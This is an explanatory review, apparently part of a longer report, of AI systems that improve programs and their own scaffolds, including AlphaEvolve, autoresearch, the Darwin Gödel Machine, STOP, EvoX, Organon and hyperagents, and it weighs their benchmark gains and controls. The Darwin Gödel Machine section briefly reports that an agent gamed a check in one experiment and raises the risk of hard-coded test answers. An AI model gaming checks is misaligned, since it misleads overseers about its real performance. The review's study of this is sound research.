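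Two other results affect AI models more directly. Training Gemini involves multiplying huge matrices, and a low-level program called a kernel splits them into tiles that fit the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the tile sizes, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. For one heavily used model, AlphaEvolve also sped up by 32% a kernel for attention, the core calculation in most language models. This makes the model faster to run but doesn't speed up its training.

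The team also lists a simplified circuit for Google's AI chips among its results, but the gain is doubtful because later design tools independently found the same saving. A year later, AlphaEvolve had a larger role in chip design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips and also credits it with a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Both claims come from the company and concern its own systems.

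### The mathematical results and their standing now

AlphaEvolve's best-known result in mathematics was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. The new method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so it can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, and the percentage saved grows with each level. For 64 × 64 matrices, three levels take 48³ = 110,592 multiplications instead of 49³ = 117,649, which is 6% fewer.

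The team tried more than 50 other open problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, often by very little. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, and the previous record was 592.

Other researchers have since matched several of these results. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions cites an independent 48-multiplication method that needs only rational numbers. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *AdaEvolve* reports 2.636 for the sum of the radii of 26 circles packed into a square, against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. However, the AlphaEvolve white paper gives 2.6358, which also rounds to 2.636. Differences this small are little use for ranking the systems, and suggest that several have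 reached roughly the same answer.

AlphaEvolve has since improved bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem, and helped solve some of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. It usually searches for an object, such as an arrangement of spheres, whose properties a program can check. Finding one doesn't show that nothing better exists. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has worked with the system, describes using it to look for counterexamples and to build intuition before finding a rigorous proof.

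### Autoresearch's 700 experiments

Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, ran autoresearch for two days in early 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent carried out 700 experiments on a small language model and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a larger model, these changes cut the time that eight H100 chips needed to train it to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

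Some of the changes fixed apparent oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and a set of weights that lacked regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting. A second round cut the time by a further 8%, to 1.65 hours. This gain was smaller than the first, even though the agent had extra human help. Karpathy explained on Hacker News that he had told it to look for ideas in another project, modded-nanogpt. The agent then wrote new architecture code as well as adjusting settings.

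Autoresearch started from a record of 2.02 hours on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025). People had just set that record by switching to a different training dataset, which cut the time by 27% from 2.76 hours. That one change reduced the time by more than both rounds of autoresearch combined. In the published version of autoresearch, the agent couldn't make such a switch however many experiments it ran, because it can't edit the file that prepares the data.

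A falling curve is also weak evidence that the agent is doing good research. If a loop keeps only improvements, its best score can never get worse, even when the suggestions are random. In *research loops and self-improvement*, Saponati (2026) therefore ran a similar loop ten times with each of three OpenAI coding models and ten times with randomly chosen settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-codex-spark beat the random choices, but GPT-5.3-codex did worse.

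Some critics told Kahn's readers that autoresearch was a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems that large labs have used for years. The loop is similar, but AutoML usually searches options that people define in advance, while a language model can add code that nobody had listed as an option, as it did in the second round.

It is unclear how original such additions are. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 77 successive records in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By April 2026, four of the records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate. But it found recent human entries similar, and four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.

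### From a faster kernel to a better model

In both autoresearch and AlphaEvolve, an AI improves something other than itself. Over 700 experiments, autoresearch's agent improved the training code of a different, much smaller model. By the end, the agent had a longer log to consult, but its base model and instructions had not changed. In Karpathy's design, a person revises the instructions. Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve's cycle "repeats recursively", but this means only that each round starts from programs that earlier rounds produced.

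AlphaEvolve's kernel can improve AlphaEvolve indirectly. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its edits, and one of those edits, the kernel, made Gemini's training faster. If Google uses the time saved to train a better Gemini, and AlphaEvolve then uses that model, the next search starts with a better model to write its edits. People deploy the kernel, decide how to use the time saved and train the new model. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback takes months.

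The 1% saving comes from the team's own measurements. Their tests also support the last link in this chain, because AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small model. The team did not measure how much a 1% saving in training improves a model, and the improvement is probably very small.

Speeding up this kernel further would also save little. Making it 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, so it originally accounted for only about 4–5% of that time. Even reducing its runtime to zero couldn't save more than that.

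A one-off saving of 1% adds little to later rounds of search. Suppose that training a model takes 100 days and that each round normally finds a new 1% saving. The first saving cuts training to 99 days, and every later run benefits from it. Suppose also, generously, that the next search gets 1% more computing as a result and finds savings 1% larger. It then saves 1.01% instead of 1%, which is an extra 14 minutes on a 99-day run. Later rounds get about the same bonus, and those extra minutes add only seconds to the savings from further searches. The second saving would reach 2% only if 1% more computing doubled what the search finds.

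Ten separate savings of 1% would shorten training by 9.6% if they all worked together, but they might not. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, used a loop like AlphaEvolve's to improve seven parts of a route-planning algorithm separately, and combining the best individual parts did not always produce the best algorithm. Even if the ten savings combined perfectly, progress would be steady, with each round saving the same 1% as the last.

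The 1% figure leaves out the engineers' time, which may matter more. Tuning a kernel like this one used to take experts several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve did it in days. If kernel tuning was delaying new models, speeding it up could bring the next Gemini forward by much more than the one day that a 1% saving takes off a 100-day training run.

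## Coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions

An agent's scaffold is also a program, so a search like AlphaEvolve's can produce agents. Between 2024 and 2025, researchers went from having one fixed agent write all the others to having each agent edit its own code.

### A fixed agent that designs other agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 as a "meta agent" that writes other agents but never changes itself. Each agent is a single Python function that receives a task, calls a language model as often as needed, and returns an answer. In every round, the meta agent reads the archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, codes it, and reviews its draft twice to make sure the idea is new. If the new agent crashes during testing, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it. The agent then joins the archive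 with its score.

The agents themselves ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds on a set of maths problems, the best one solved 53.4% of the held-out problems, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven hand-designed agents. On graduate-level science questions, the lead was only 3 points, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer those questions, which no arrangement of calls to the model can supply.

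Some weak agents contributed ideas to better ones later. In a run on visual logic puzzles, the best agent refined its answers using several kinds of feedback. The ideas for this method first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in agents that didn't score especially well.

Hu and colleagues suggest improving the meta agent in the same way but leave that to future work. Using the best agent as the meta agent would probably not have helped, because the search had selected it for answering exam questions, not for programming other agents.

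### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, therefore used a coding agent and dropped the separate designer. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the archive, picks an improvement and writes the next agent. "Best" takes account of money and time as well as accuracy:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)

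Cost and time are averages per problem, and neither of the last two terms can fall below zero.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects that people have checked are solvable. Over 15 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, the agent's score on 50 of these tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The score fluctuated along the way, reaching 47% in round 9, falling to 27% in round 13 and rising to 53% in round 14.

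At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting it. It soon wrote tools for editing part of a file, and in round 9 it added one that finds where code defines a given name. These tools did little for tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. In a separate run on competition mathematics and science questions, the main agent often just passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, and the scores barely changed.

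### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also has agents edit themselves, but it doesn't always choose the best agent to do so. It started with a deliberately simple agent that had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for showing or overwriting a whole file.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. Let αᵢ be the share of tasks that agent i solved, and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

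wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The first factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second halves an agent's weight if it has one working child and cuts it to a fifth if it has four. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% but has no children gets 0.27, so the search is almost three times as likely to pick it. Even an agent that solves 20% has a small chance of being picked.

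Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent's failure on a task. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It lists possible improvements, chooses one and writes it up in the style of a GitHub issue. Its instructions are to choose an improvement that would help on any project, not just the one in the log. Showing o1 the private tests could still lead to edits that hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues read logs and edits and found no sign of this, although an agent did game a check in a separate experiment.

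The parent then receives the issue as a coding task, with its own code as the repository to change, and the edited copy becomes the child.

Some children can no longer edit files, which makes them useless for both the benchmark and further self-modification. A first test on 10 tasks identifies these children, and the search discards them. In the SWE-bench run, the rest attempt 50 more tasks. A child goes on to another 140 only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, which reserves the longest test for promising agents. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

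### Eighty rounds of self-editing

A run lasted 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each. On SWE-bench, this took about two weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and powered the agents on the SWE-bench tasks. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. All 200 came from three Python projects, and about three quarters came from one of them, the web framework Django. The result is therefore weaker evidence about software in general than a result on 200 tasks from more varied projects would be.

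Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM separately on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, where o3-mini solved the tasks and Claude again made the edits. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225 tasks. The gain on the 50 tasks probably includes some luck, since the search used them to pick the agent. If the final agent repeated its 19 successes on those 50, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%, compared with about 14% for the starting agent. So the score roughly doubled on tasks that had played almost no part in the search.

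The gains also carried over between the benchmarks, but unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. This is probably because Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so agents developed on them have little need to improve at navigating large projects. A version of the DGM that was given only Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as the version that was given tasks in every language. The edited scaffolds also helped other base models, though by very different amounts.

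### What the agents wrote

The tool that the invented agent wrote for itself has a real counterpart in the DGM. One of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent replaced the file-overwrite command with a find-and-replace command. If the text to find occurs more than once, the tool makes no change and reports the number of matches, because it has no way to tell which one to replace. Another edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.

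Other edits changed how the agent worked. An early one added a check that made the agent try again if its fix was empty or changed only test files. A later one had the agent write up to three valid fixes, run the project's existing tests on each, and ask a model to choose among them. The next edit showed the agent its earlier fixes and their test results before it wrote another, and used the model only to break ties. These edits build on one another, because the check for empty fixes determines which fixes count as valid.

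The editing tools seem easy to find. The Self-Improving Coding Agent wrote similar ones early on. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to run two lines of self-editing agents, starting from an agent derived from the DGM's code. Both lines had text replacement and line-range viewing within three rounds. It is encouraging that the search reliably finds and fixes a real weakness. But part of the DGM's improvement came from repairing an obvious handicap in the starting agent, and gains of that kind can't continue for long.

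### What self-editing and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores in the table are for the 50-task set.

| Version | Which agent makes the edit | Which agent it edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The chosen parent | Itself; any agent in the archive may be chosen | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | The starting agent | Any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
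| Greedy | The best agent so far | Itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The newest working agent | Itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the control run, where the agent making the changes stayed fixed, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, almost two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain. An agent that never modified itself could therefore have found most of the improvement, given an archive to work from and a test to select by.

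The other 11 points may come from self-modification, and there is some evidence of how. In the full run, 41 of 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) with the fixed improver. The starting agent could only rewrite whole files, and the files grew as the agents gained features, so it probably broke more of them than a parent with the replacement tool did. If so, some later agents were better improvers, at least in that they did less damage.

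The comparison is weaker because the versions had different budgets, though they ran for the same number of rounds. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the fixed-improver and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. The table also gives only one score for each reduced version, so it is hard to know how much another run would differ. Zhang and colleagues did run the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the reduced versions vary about as much, noise alone is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap.

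The advantage was much smaller when Yang and colleagues ran their own fixed-improver control with 2026 models. On 120 SWE-bench tasks, self-editing beat the fixed improver by 1.6 points in one model family and 2.9 in the other, or two to four tasks. Their search differs from the DGM in other ways, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a stronger model may make fewer mistakes with crude tools, so better tools would add less to its skill as an improver.

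Removing the archive lowered scores the most, but the drop in the table overstates the archive's effect, because the no-archive version not only discards old agents but also stops selecting by score. It always builds on the newest agent that can edit code, even if that agent scored worse than its parent. The greedy version is a better comparison because it still builds on the best agent and excludes only the weaker parents. Compared with the greedy version, building on weaker agents as well added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

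This might help for several reasons. An agent can score poorly because it implements a good idea badly. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, describe two DGM agents that both tried to make file editing more precise; one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. A search that tried only the first might have abandoned the idea. An agent can also score poorly by chance. If its true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 tasks will fall below 34% about one time in six. Finally, some changes help only after later changes build on them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, so a greedy search would not have continued from either.

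An improver can also use an archive to decide what to fix. In the DGM, each edit starts from one agent's failure on one task, which may be a fluke. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's. This requires no extra testing because the archive already holds the records. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the system's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do, reached 77.9% from the same start and the same number of tests. Without the comparisons between agents, the new system reached only 74.6%.

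### Solving bugs and modifying oneself

The DGM selects for high scores on coding benchmarks and never measures how good an agent is at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher score means better coding, and that better coding means better self-modification, so selecting for scores would also select for better improvers. If they are wrong, the scores could keep rising while the agents got no better at changing themselves.

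There are good reasons for the assumption. The DGM presents self-modification to an agent as an issue to resolve in a code repository, which is also the form of a SWE-bench task. Work by Yang and colleagues supports the link from the opposite direction, since practice at self-modification can evidently produce tools that help with other people's code, though not every time. Their agents saw no benchmark tasks or scores during the search and worked only on their own code, using records of earlier rounds of self-editing. Afterwards, the better of the two agents from the GPT-5.6 search solved 55.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 43.8% for the starting agent. The other agent barely improved, at 44.9%. In the DeepSeek search, both agents gained about 7 percentage points.

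But self-modification also requires deciding what to change before writing the edit. In the DGM, o1 made that decision, and the benchmark didn't test whether the agents could. A SWE-bench task starts with a description of what is wrong, but an agent trying to improve itself has to diagnose the problem from its own failures.

Some edits also raise an agent's score without making it much better at modifying itself. For example, writing three fixes and keeping the best helps if good fixes do better than bad ones on the project's tests. But when an agent changes its own code, its tests can show that a new tool runs, not that the agent will now solve more problems.

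The Polyglot run is weaker evidence for the assumption than the SWE-bench run, because one model solved the tasks and another edited the scaffold. The final scaffold more than doubled the score of o3-mini, which solved the tasks, but raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the edits, only from 32.0% to 33.3%. The search had mostly found a scaffold that suited o3-mini, and it had hardly made Claude a better coder by the benchmark's measure. In the SWE-bench run, Claude did both jobs.

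### The same kind of agent with 2026 models

The DGM's scores reflect the models available at the time. Without any self-editing, the starting agent that Yang and colleagues derived from the DGM's code solved 75.0% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 81.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DGM's final score of 50.0% was on a different set of 200 tasks, but the gap is so large that the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain it. Newer models seem to have raised this simple agent's score more than 80 rounds of self-editing did.

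Searches have also become faster. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) tested the DGM's original agent with o3-mini and got the same 14.2% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Their own search then reached 35.1% in 30 steps, while the DGM had reached 30.7% in 80. Three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Some of the gain may come from newer models, since GPT-5 mini made the edits and GPT-5.4 judged them.

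Self-editing still helps agents that run on the stronger models. Yang and colleagues raised the DeepSeek agent's score from 81.7% to 86.7%, and Liu and colleagues raised the score of an agent running on the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Liu and colleagues also developed a scaffold on Polyglot, which solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark when they ran it with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

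An agent that starts at 81.7% can gain at most 18.3 points, so gains of 5 or 10 points are easier to compare with the DGM's 30 as a share of the tasks that each starting agent failed. By this measure, the net gain was 38% for the DGM, 32% for the Qwen agent and 27% for the DeepSeek agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the better of the two self-edited agents gained only 10%, and the other gained nothing.

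## Systems that can rewrite their own improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their tools, but a fixed prompt still determined what each agent should work on next. Several other systems can also rewrite that step or the rules for choosing which candidate to build on. One of the first, from 2023, is simple enough to write out in three lines.

### STOP and its seed improver

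Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, treat an improver I as a program that takes a task and returns a better solution to it. A task consists of a starting solution s and a utility function u that scores solutions. The improver can call a language model L while it works:

s_new = I(u, s, L)

The seed improver asks the model for several improved versions of s, scores each one with u and returns the best.

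An improver is also a piece of text, so it can take the place of s. It then needs a utility function of its own, the meta-utility, which is the average score of the solutions that the improver produces on n ordinary tasks:

û(I) = [u₁(I(u₁, s₁, L)) + … + uₙ(I(uₙ, sₙ, L))] / n

In each round, the current improver works on its own code and tries to raise û:

I_new = I(û, I, L)

The Darwin Gödel Machine scores an agent by the bugs it fixes. STOP scores an improver by the quality of other programs after it has worked on them, which is closer to measuring the skill that recursion requires. But the tasks used for scoring don't include improving an improver, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that a program can get better at those tasks without getting better at improving itself.

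The main test used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labeled odd or even according to the number of ones in certain hidden positions. Some labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement.

An improver from the fourth round also beat the seed on five tasks not used in its development. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it raised the score from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on an assignment problem only from 20.6% to 22.1%. During self-improvement, GPT-4 received a template with blanks in place of the task, so it couldn't write in anything specific to parity, though the scoring could still favour changes that happened to suit parity.

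Most of GPT-4's ideas were well-known search methods. It often proposed beam search, which keeps the few best attempts and builds on each. Other ideas included improving one function at a time and simulated annealing, which accepts worse solutions early in a search but fewer of them later. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms, but many of them altered random characters, which had almost no chance of working.

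### Stronger and weaker models

When GPT-3.5 ran the same loop, it made the improver worse on average, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the puzzle against 61% for GPT-4, which tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time, so the decline wasn't due to GPT-3.5 being worse at the puzzle.

GPT-3.5 had more trouble editing the improver. One of its ideas was to replace strings at random, with a small chance of changing each line. That did little damage to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. With a third model, Mixtral, performance declined more slowly because many of its edits, such as improving the documentation, did almost nothing.

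*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a similar divide. Three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits when used to run Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents, so the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that makes bad edits is a greater risk when the improver is editable, because it can damage the program it needs to make the next edit.

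Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a smaller part of the procedure editable. It evolves both the prompts for a task and the "mutation prompts", the instructions the model follows to alter those task prompts. Zelikman and colleagues distinguish this kind of work from STOP, which searches for a better scaffold rather than a better prompt. They don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the base model never changes.

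### EvoX rewrites its strategy when progress stalls

STOP rewrites its improver before using it on new tasks, while *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) rewrites part of its procedure during a search. EvoX starts from a search like AlphaEvolve's, in which a model edits a population of programs. It rewrites the search strategy, a short program that decides which parent program to edit, which other programs to show the model, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or a change of any kind.

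EvoX uses a strategy for a window of W candidates, normally a tenth of the budget, and compares the best score before and after. If the gain is below a threshold, GPT-5 writes a new strategy. It sees the state of the population and a record of earlier strategies, each with a score:

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W

The logarithm weights a gain more heavily when it starts from a higher score, where gains are usually harder to find. The population carries over when the strategy changes, so the search keeps its earlier work.

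In one run, EvoX had to write a filter for a noisy signal. It began by choosing parents at random and stalled by candidate 20. It then tried refining only the best program, which didn't help because that program was a simple moving average. At candidate 40, it began pairing programs with complementary strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a faster one, and the run's biggest improvement followed. EvoX later tried larger redesigns and finally small adjustments. Its final score was 34% higher than that of a search that chose parents at random throughout.

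On 172 open-ended computer science problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of three rival systems. But those systems differ from EvoX in many ways, so the random strategy that EvoX starts from is a better control. On 14 mathematical and systems tasks, each run with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, EvoX's average score beat that of the unchanging random strategy in 26 of 28 comparisons, and in the other two the difference was small. All searches tested the same number of candidates, though EvoX made extra calls to GPT-5 to write its strategies.

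This is good evidence that changing strategy works better than choosing at random. It is weaker evidence about recursion because GPT-5, not the current strategy, writes each new one. GPT-5 follows a fixed prompt and is called whenever a fixed rule detects that progress has stalled.

Some of these gains may not require rewriting the strategy. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) leave their improver unchanged but let it look through the whole search history and test ideas before submitting an edit. The resulting agent scored 92.8% on the harder held-out questions in a benchmark about payment data, compared with 30.4% for GEPA, an optimiser that revises a prompt in a single model call using the failures it is shown.

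### Organon

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes much more of the procedure editable. One agent runs the search and can change how it chooses parents, which programs it keeps, its memory, its diagnostic tools, its instructions to the worker agents that write candidates, and its own main loop. It can't change the official evaluator or the budget of 100 candidates. The agent decides how many candidates to try in each batch, then reviews the results and makes any changes to itself before starting the next one.

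On a task about sorting stacked boxes, the agent found that redesigns had produced large gains only when the parent programs were smaller than about 27 kilobytes. It started to favour small parents, then found that its rule for keeping the top scorers had been deleting them, and changed that rule too. In another run, one of the agent's own edits reversed the survival rule, so the search kept the five weakest programs. The agent fixed the mistake and then revived a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from it.

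These are real changes to an improvement procedure, including corrections of earlier changes. Organon also scored best on all ten programming contest problems when it used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the same number of candidates as EvoX. Its average was 2,478.6, 20.5% above EvoX's 2,056.3. It produced the fastest code for three of four GPU workloads but trailed EvoX on two of three mathematical tasks. On four systems tasks, most differences were tiny.

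It is hard to say how much of Organon's lead comes from its revisions, because no control run had self-modification switched off. The agent could also build tools that ran and measured code, and it built measurement tools of some kind on 19 of the 21 tasks. A fixed agent given similar tools might have done nearly as well.

Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. However, the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without any revisions. They acknowledge that repeated runs and controlled comparisons are still needed. Organon also starts each task afresh, and they leave carrying its revisions over to the next task for future work.

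### A task agent and its improver in one program

Hyperagents are designed to carry such improvements over. Each has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes the improvements and can edit both agents. Zhang and colleagues keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and choose parents in much the same way.

Making the improvement procedure editable is meant to let a system improve itself outside programming, where getting better at the tasks doesn't make an agent better at editing code. The procedure can in principle still get better, because the system can edit it.

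The first version is deliberately crude. Its task agent makes one call to a model and returns the answer. Its improver can use a command line and a file editor, and its main instruction is "Modify any part of the codebase". The improver also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

Each run in the main experiment lasted 100 rounds and covered two tasks. In the first, agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. In the second, they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. They practised by writing rewards for walking forward and were tested on a held-out task, writing a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the edits.

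The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of each version, including a fixed-improver control. DGM-custom is a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed prompt for choosing improvements, which people had adapted to these jobs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
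| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM-custom | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system significantly outperformed the fixed improver on both tasks, a much clearer result than the Darwin Gödel Machine's own control gave. On the paper-judging task, the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early improvement came from learning the right one. One agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent that formatted its answers correctly but had no judgment would score about 0.5. Only the improvement from there to 0.710 reflects better decisions.

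The fixed improver's median of 0.0 therefore suggests that in most runs it never reliably solved the format problem. That also held back its work on the robot, because an agent had to get at least one of ten papers right and produce at least one working reward before it could move to the full training tasks for either job.

DGM-custom is a fairer comparison because its prompt, although fixed, told the model to study logs and reports of earlier attempts. The full system scored higher, but the difference wasn't significant on either task. The search seems to have replaced a vague instruction with a procedure about as good as a handwritten one. This is useful because nobody had to write the procedure, but a fixed improver with a better initial prompt might have produced much of the same improvement.

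Hyperagents had no advantage on programming tasks, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's original prompt was already suitable. They improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the older system improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

### Moving an improver to a new subject

To measure an improver separately from the agent it improves, Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k, or imp@k. The improver starts from a given task agent and produces k new ones, each built from that agent or one of its descendants. Then:

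imp@k = (score of the best new agent) − (score of the starting agent)

The experiments use validation tasks to select the best new agent and separate test tasks to compute the scores. The improver stays fixed for all k rounds, so the result doesn't depend on how well it can rewrite itself.

They used this measure on a new subject, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From each of the five earlier runs, they took one hyperagent to transfer. They didn't simply take the top scorer. For each agent i, they calculated the average over its descendants j of

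(score of j − score of i) × 0.6^d

where d is the number of generations between them. The agent with the highest average was the one whose descendants improved most, with quick improvements counting for more.

After 50 rounds, the agents produced by the transferred hyperagents had a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for those produced by the original hyperagent. Zhang and colleagues also transferred each half of the program alone to find out which half was responsible for the difference.

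| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs, from lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The first and third rows matter most because both improvers start from the same task agent and have the same number of rounds. The evolved improver does better every time. This is much stronger evidence that the improver itself is better than a rising benchmark score would be, because the starting task agent can't explain the difference. However, the budgets weren't quite equal. An evolved improver may make more model calls in a round, up to a time limit, and the comparison didn't control for that.

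The original task agent also scored 0.0 on maths grading because its answers were in the wrong format. The evolved improvers came from runs in which their ancestors had faced the same problem with paper decisions. They may have become good at improving agents in general, or good at spotting and repairing this fault, and a test that starts from a score of 0.0 can't fully distinguish these possibilities.

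Fixing the format can't account for the whole 0.620. A grading prompt from one of the runs contains an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks, the highest of four possible grades. If that estimate is right, an agent that gave every solution full marks would score around 0.35. The evolved improvers did much better, so they must also have made the grading more accurate. But the original improver mostly failed to fix the format, so we can't tell from its scores how well it would have improved the grading itself.

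A better test would start both improvers from a task agent that already answers in the right format. Zhang and colleagues did this only with a transferred improver, which they started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had written for this benchmark. Over 200 rounds, the score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test tasks and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. Without a matching run of the original improver, these results don't show whether the transfer helped, but they do suggest that gains can be small once the format is no longer a problem.

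### What the hyperagents wrote for themselves

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to general tools that the improvers built without being told to. One was a performance tracker, which records every version's score. It compares the average of the latest five scores with the average of the previous five, so an improver can tell a lasting gain from a lucky result.

Another was a memory file. According to its notes from one run, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and version 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. Version 66 then accepted too many papers (94%). The explanation in the notes was an overcorrection in the previous version, and the proposed fix was a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection. Other improvers wrote code to detect this kind of lopsided judging, or planned bold changes early in a run and cautious ones near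 the end.

These tools would plausibly help with almost any subject, which fits the transfer result. But this explanation comes from reading the code, and nobody tested it by removing the memory or the tracker from a transferred improver to see whether its score fell. Much simpler changes, such as reading the error messages from earlier tests, might explain most of the benefit.

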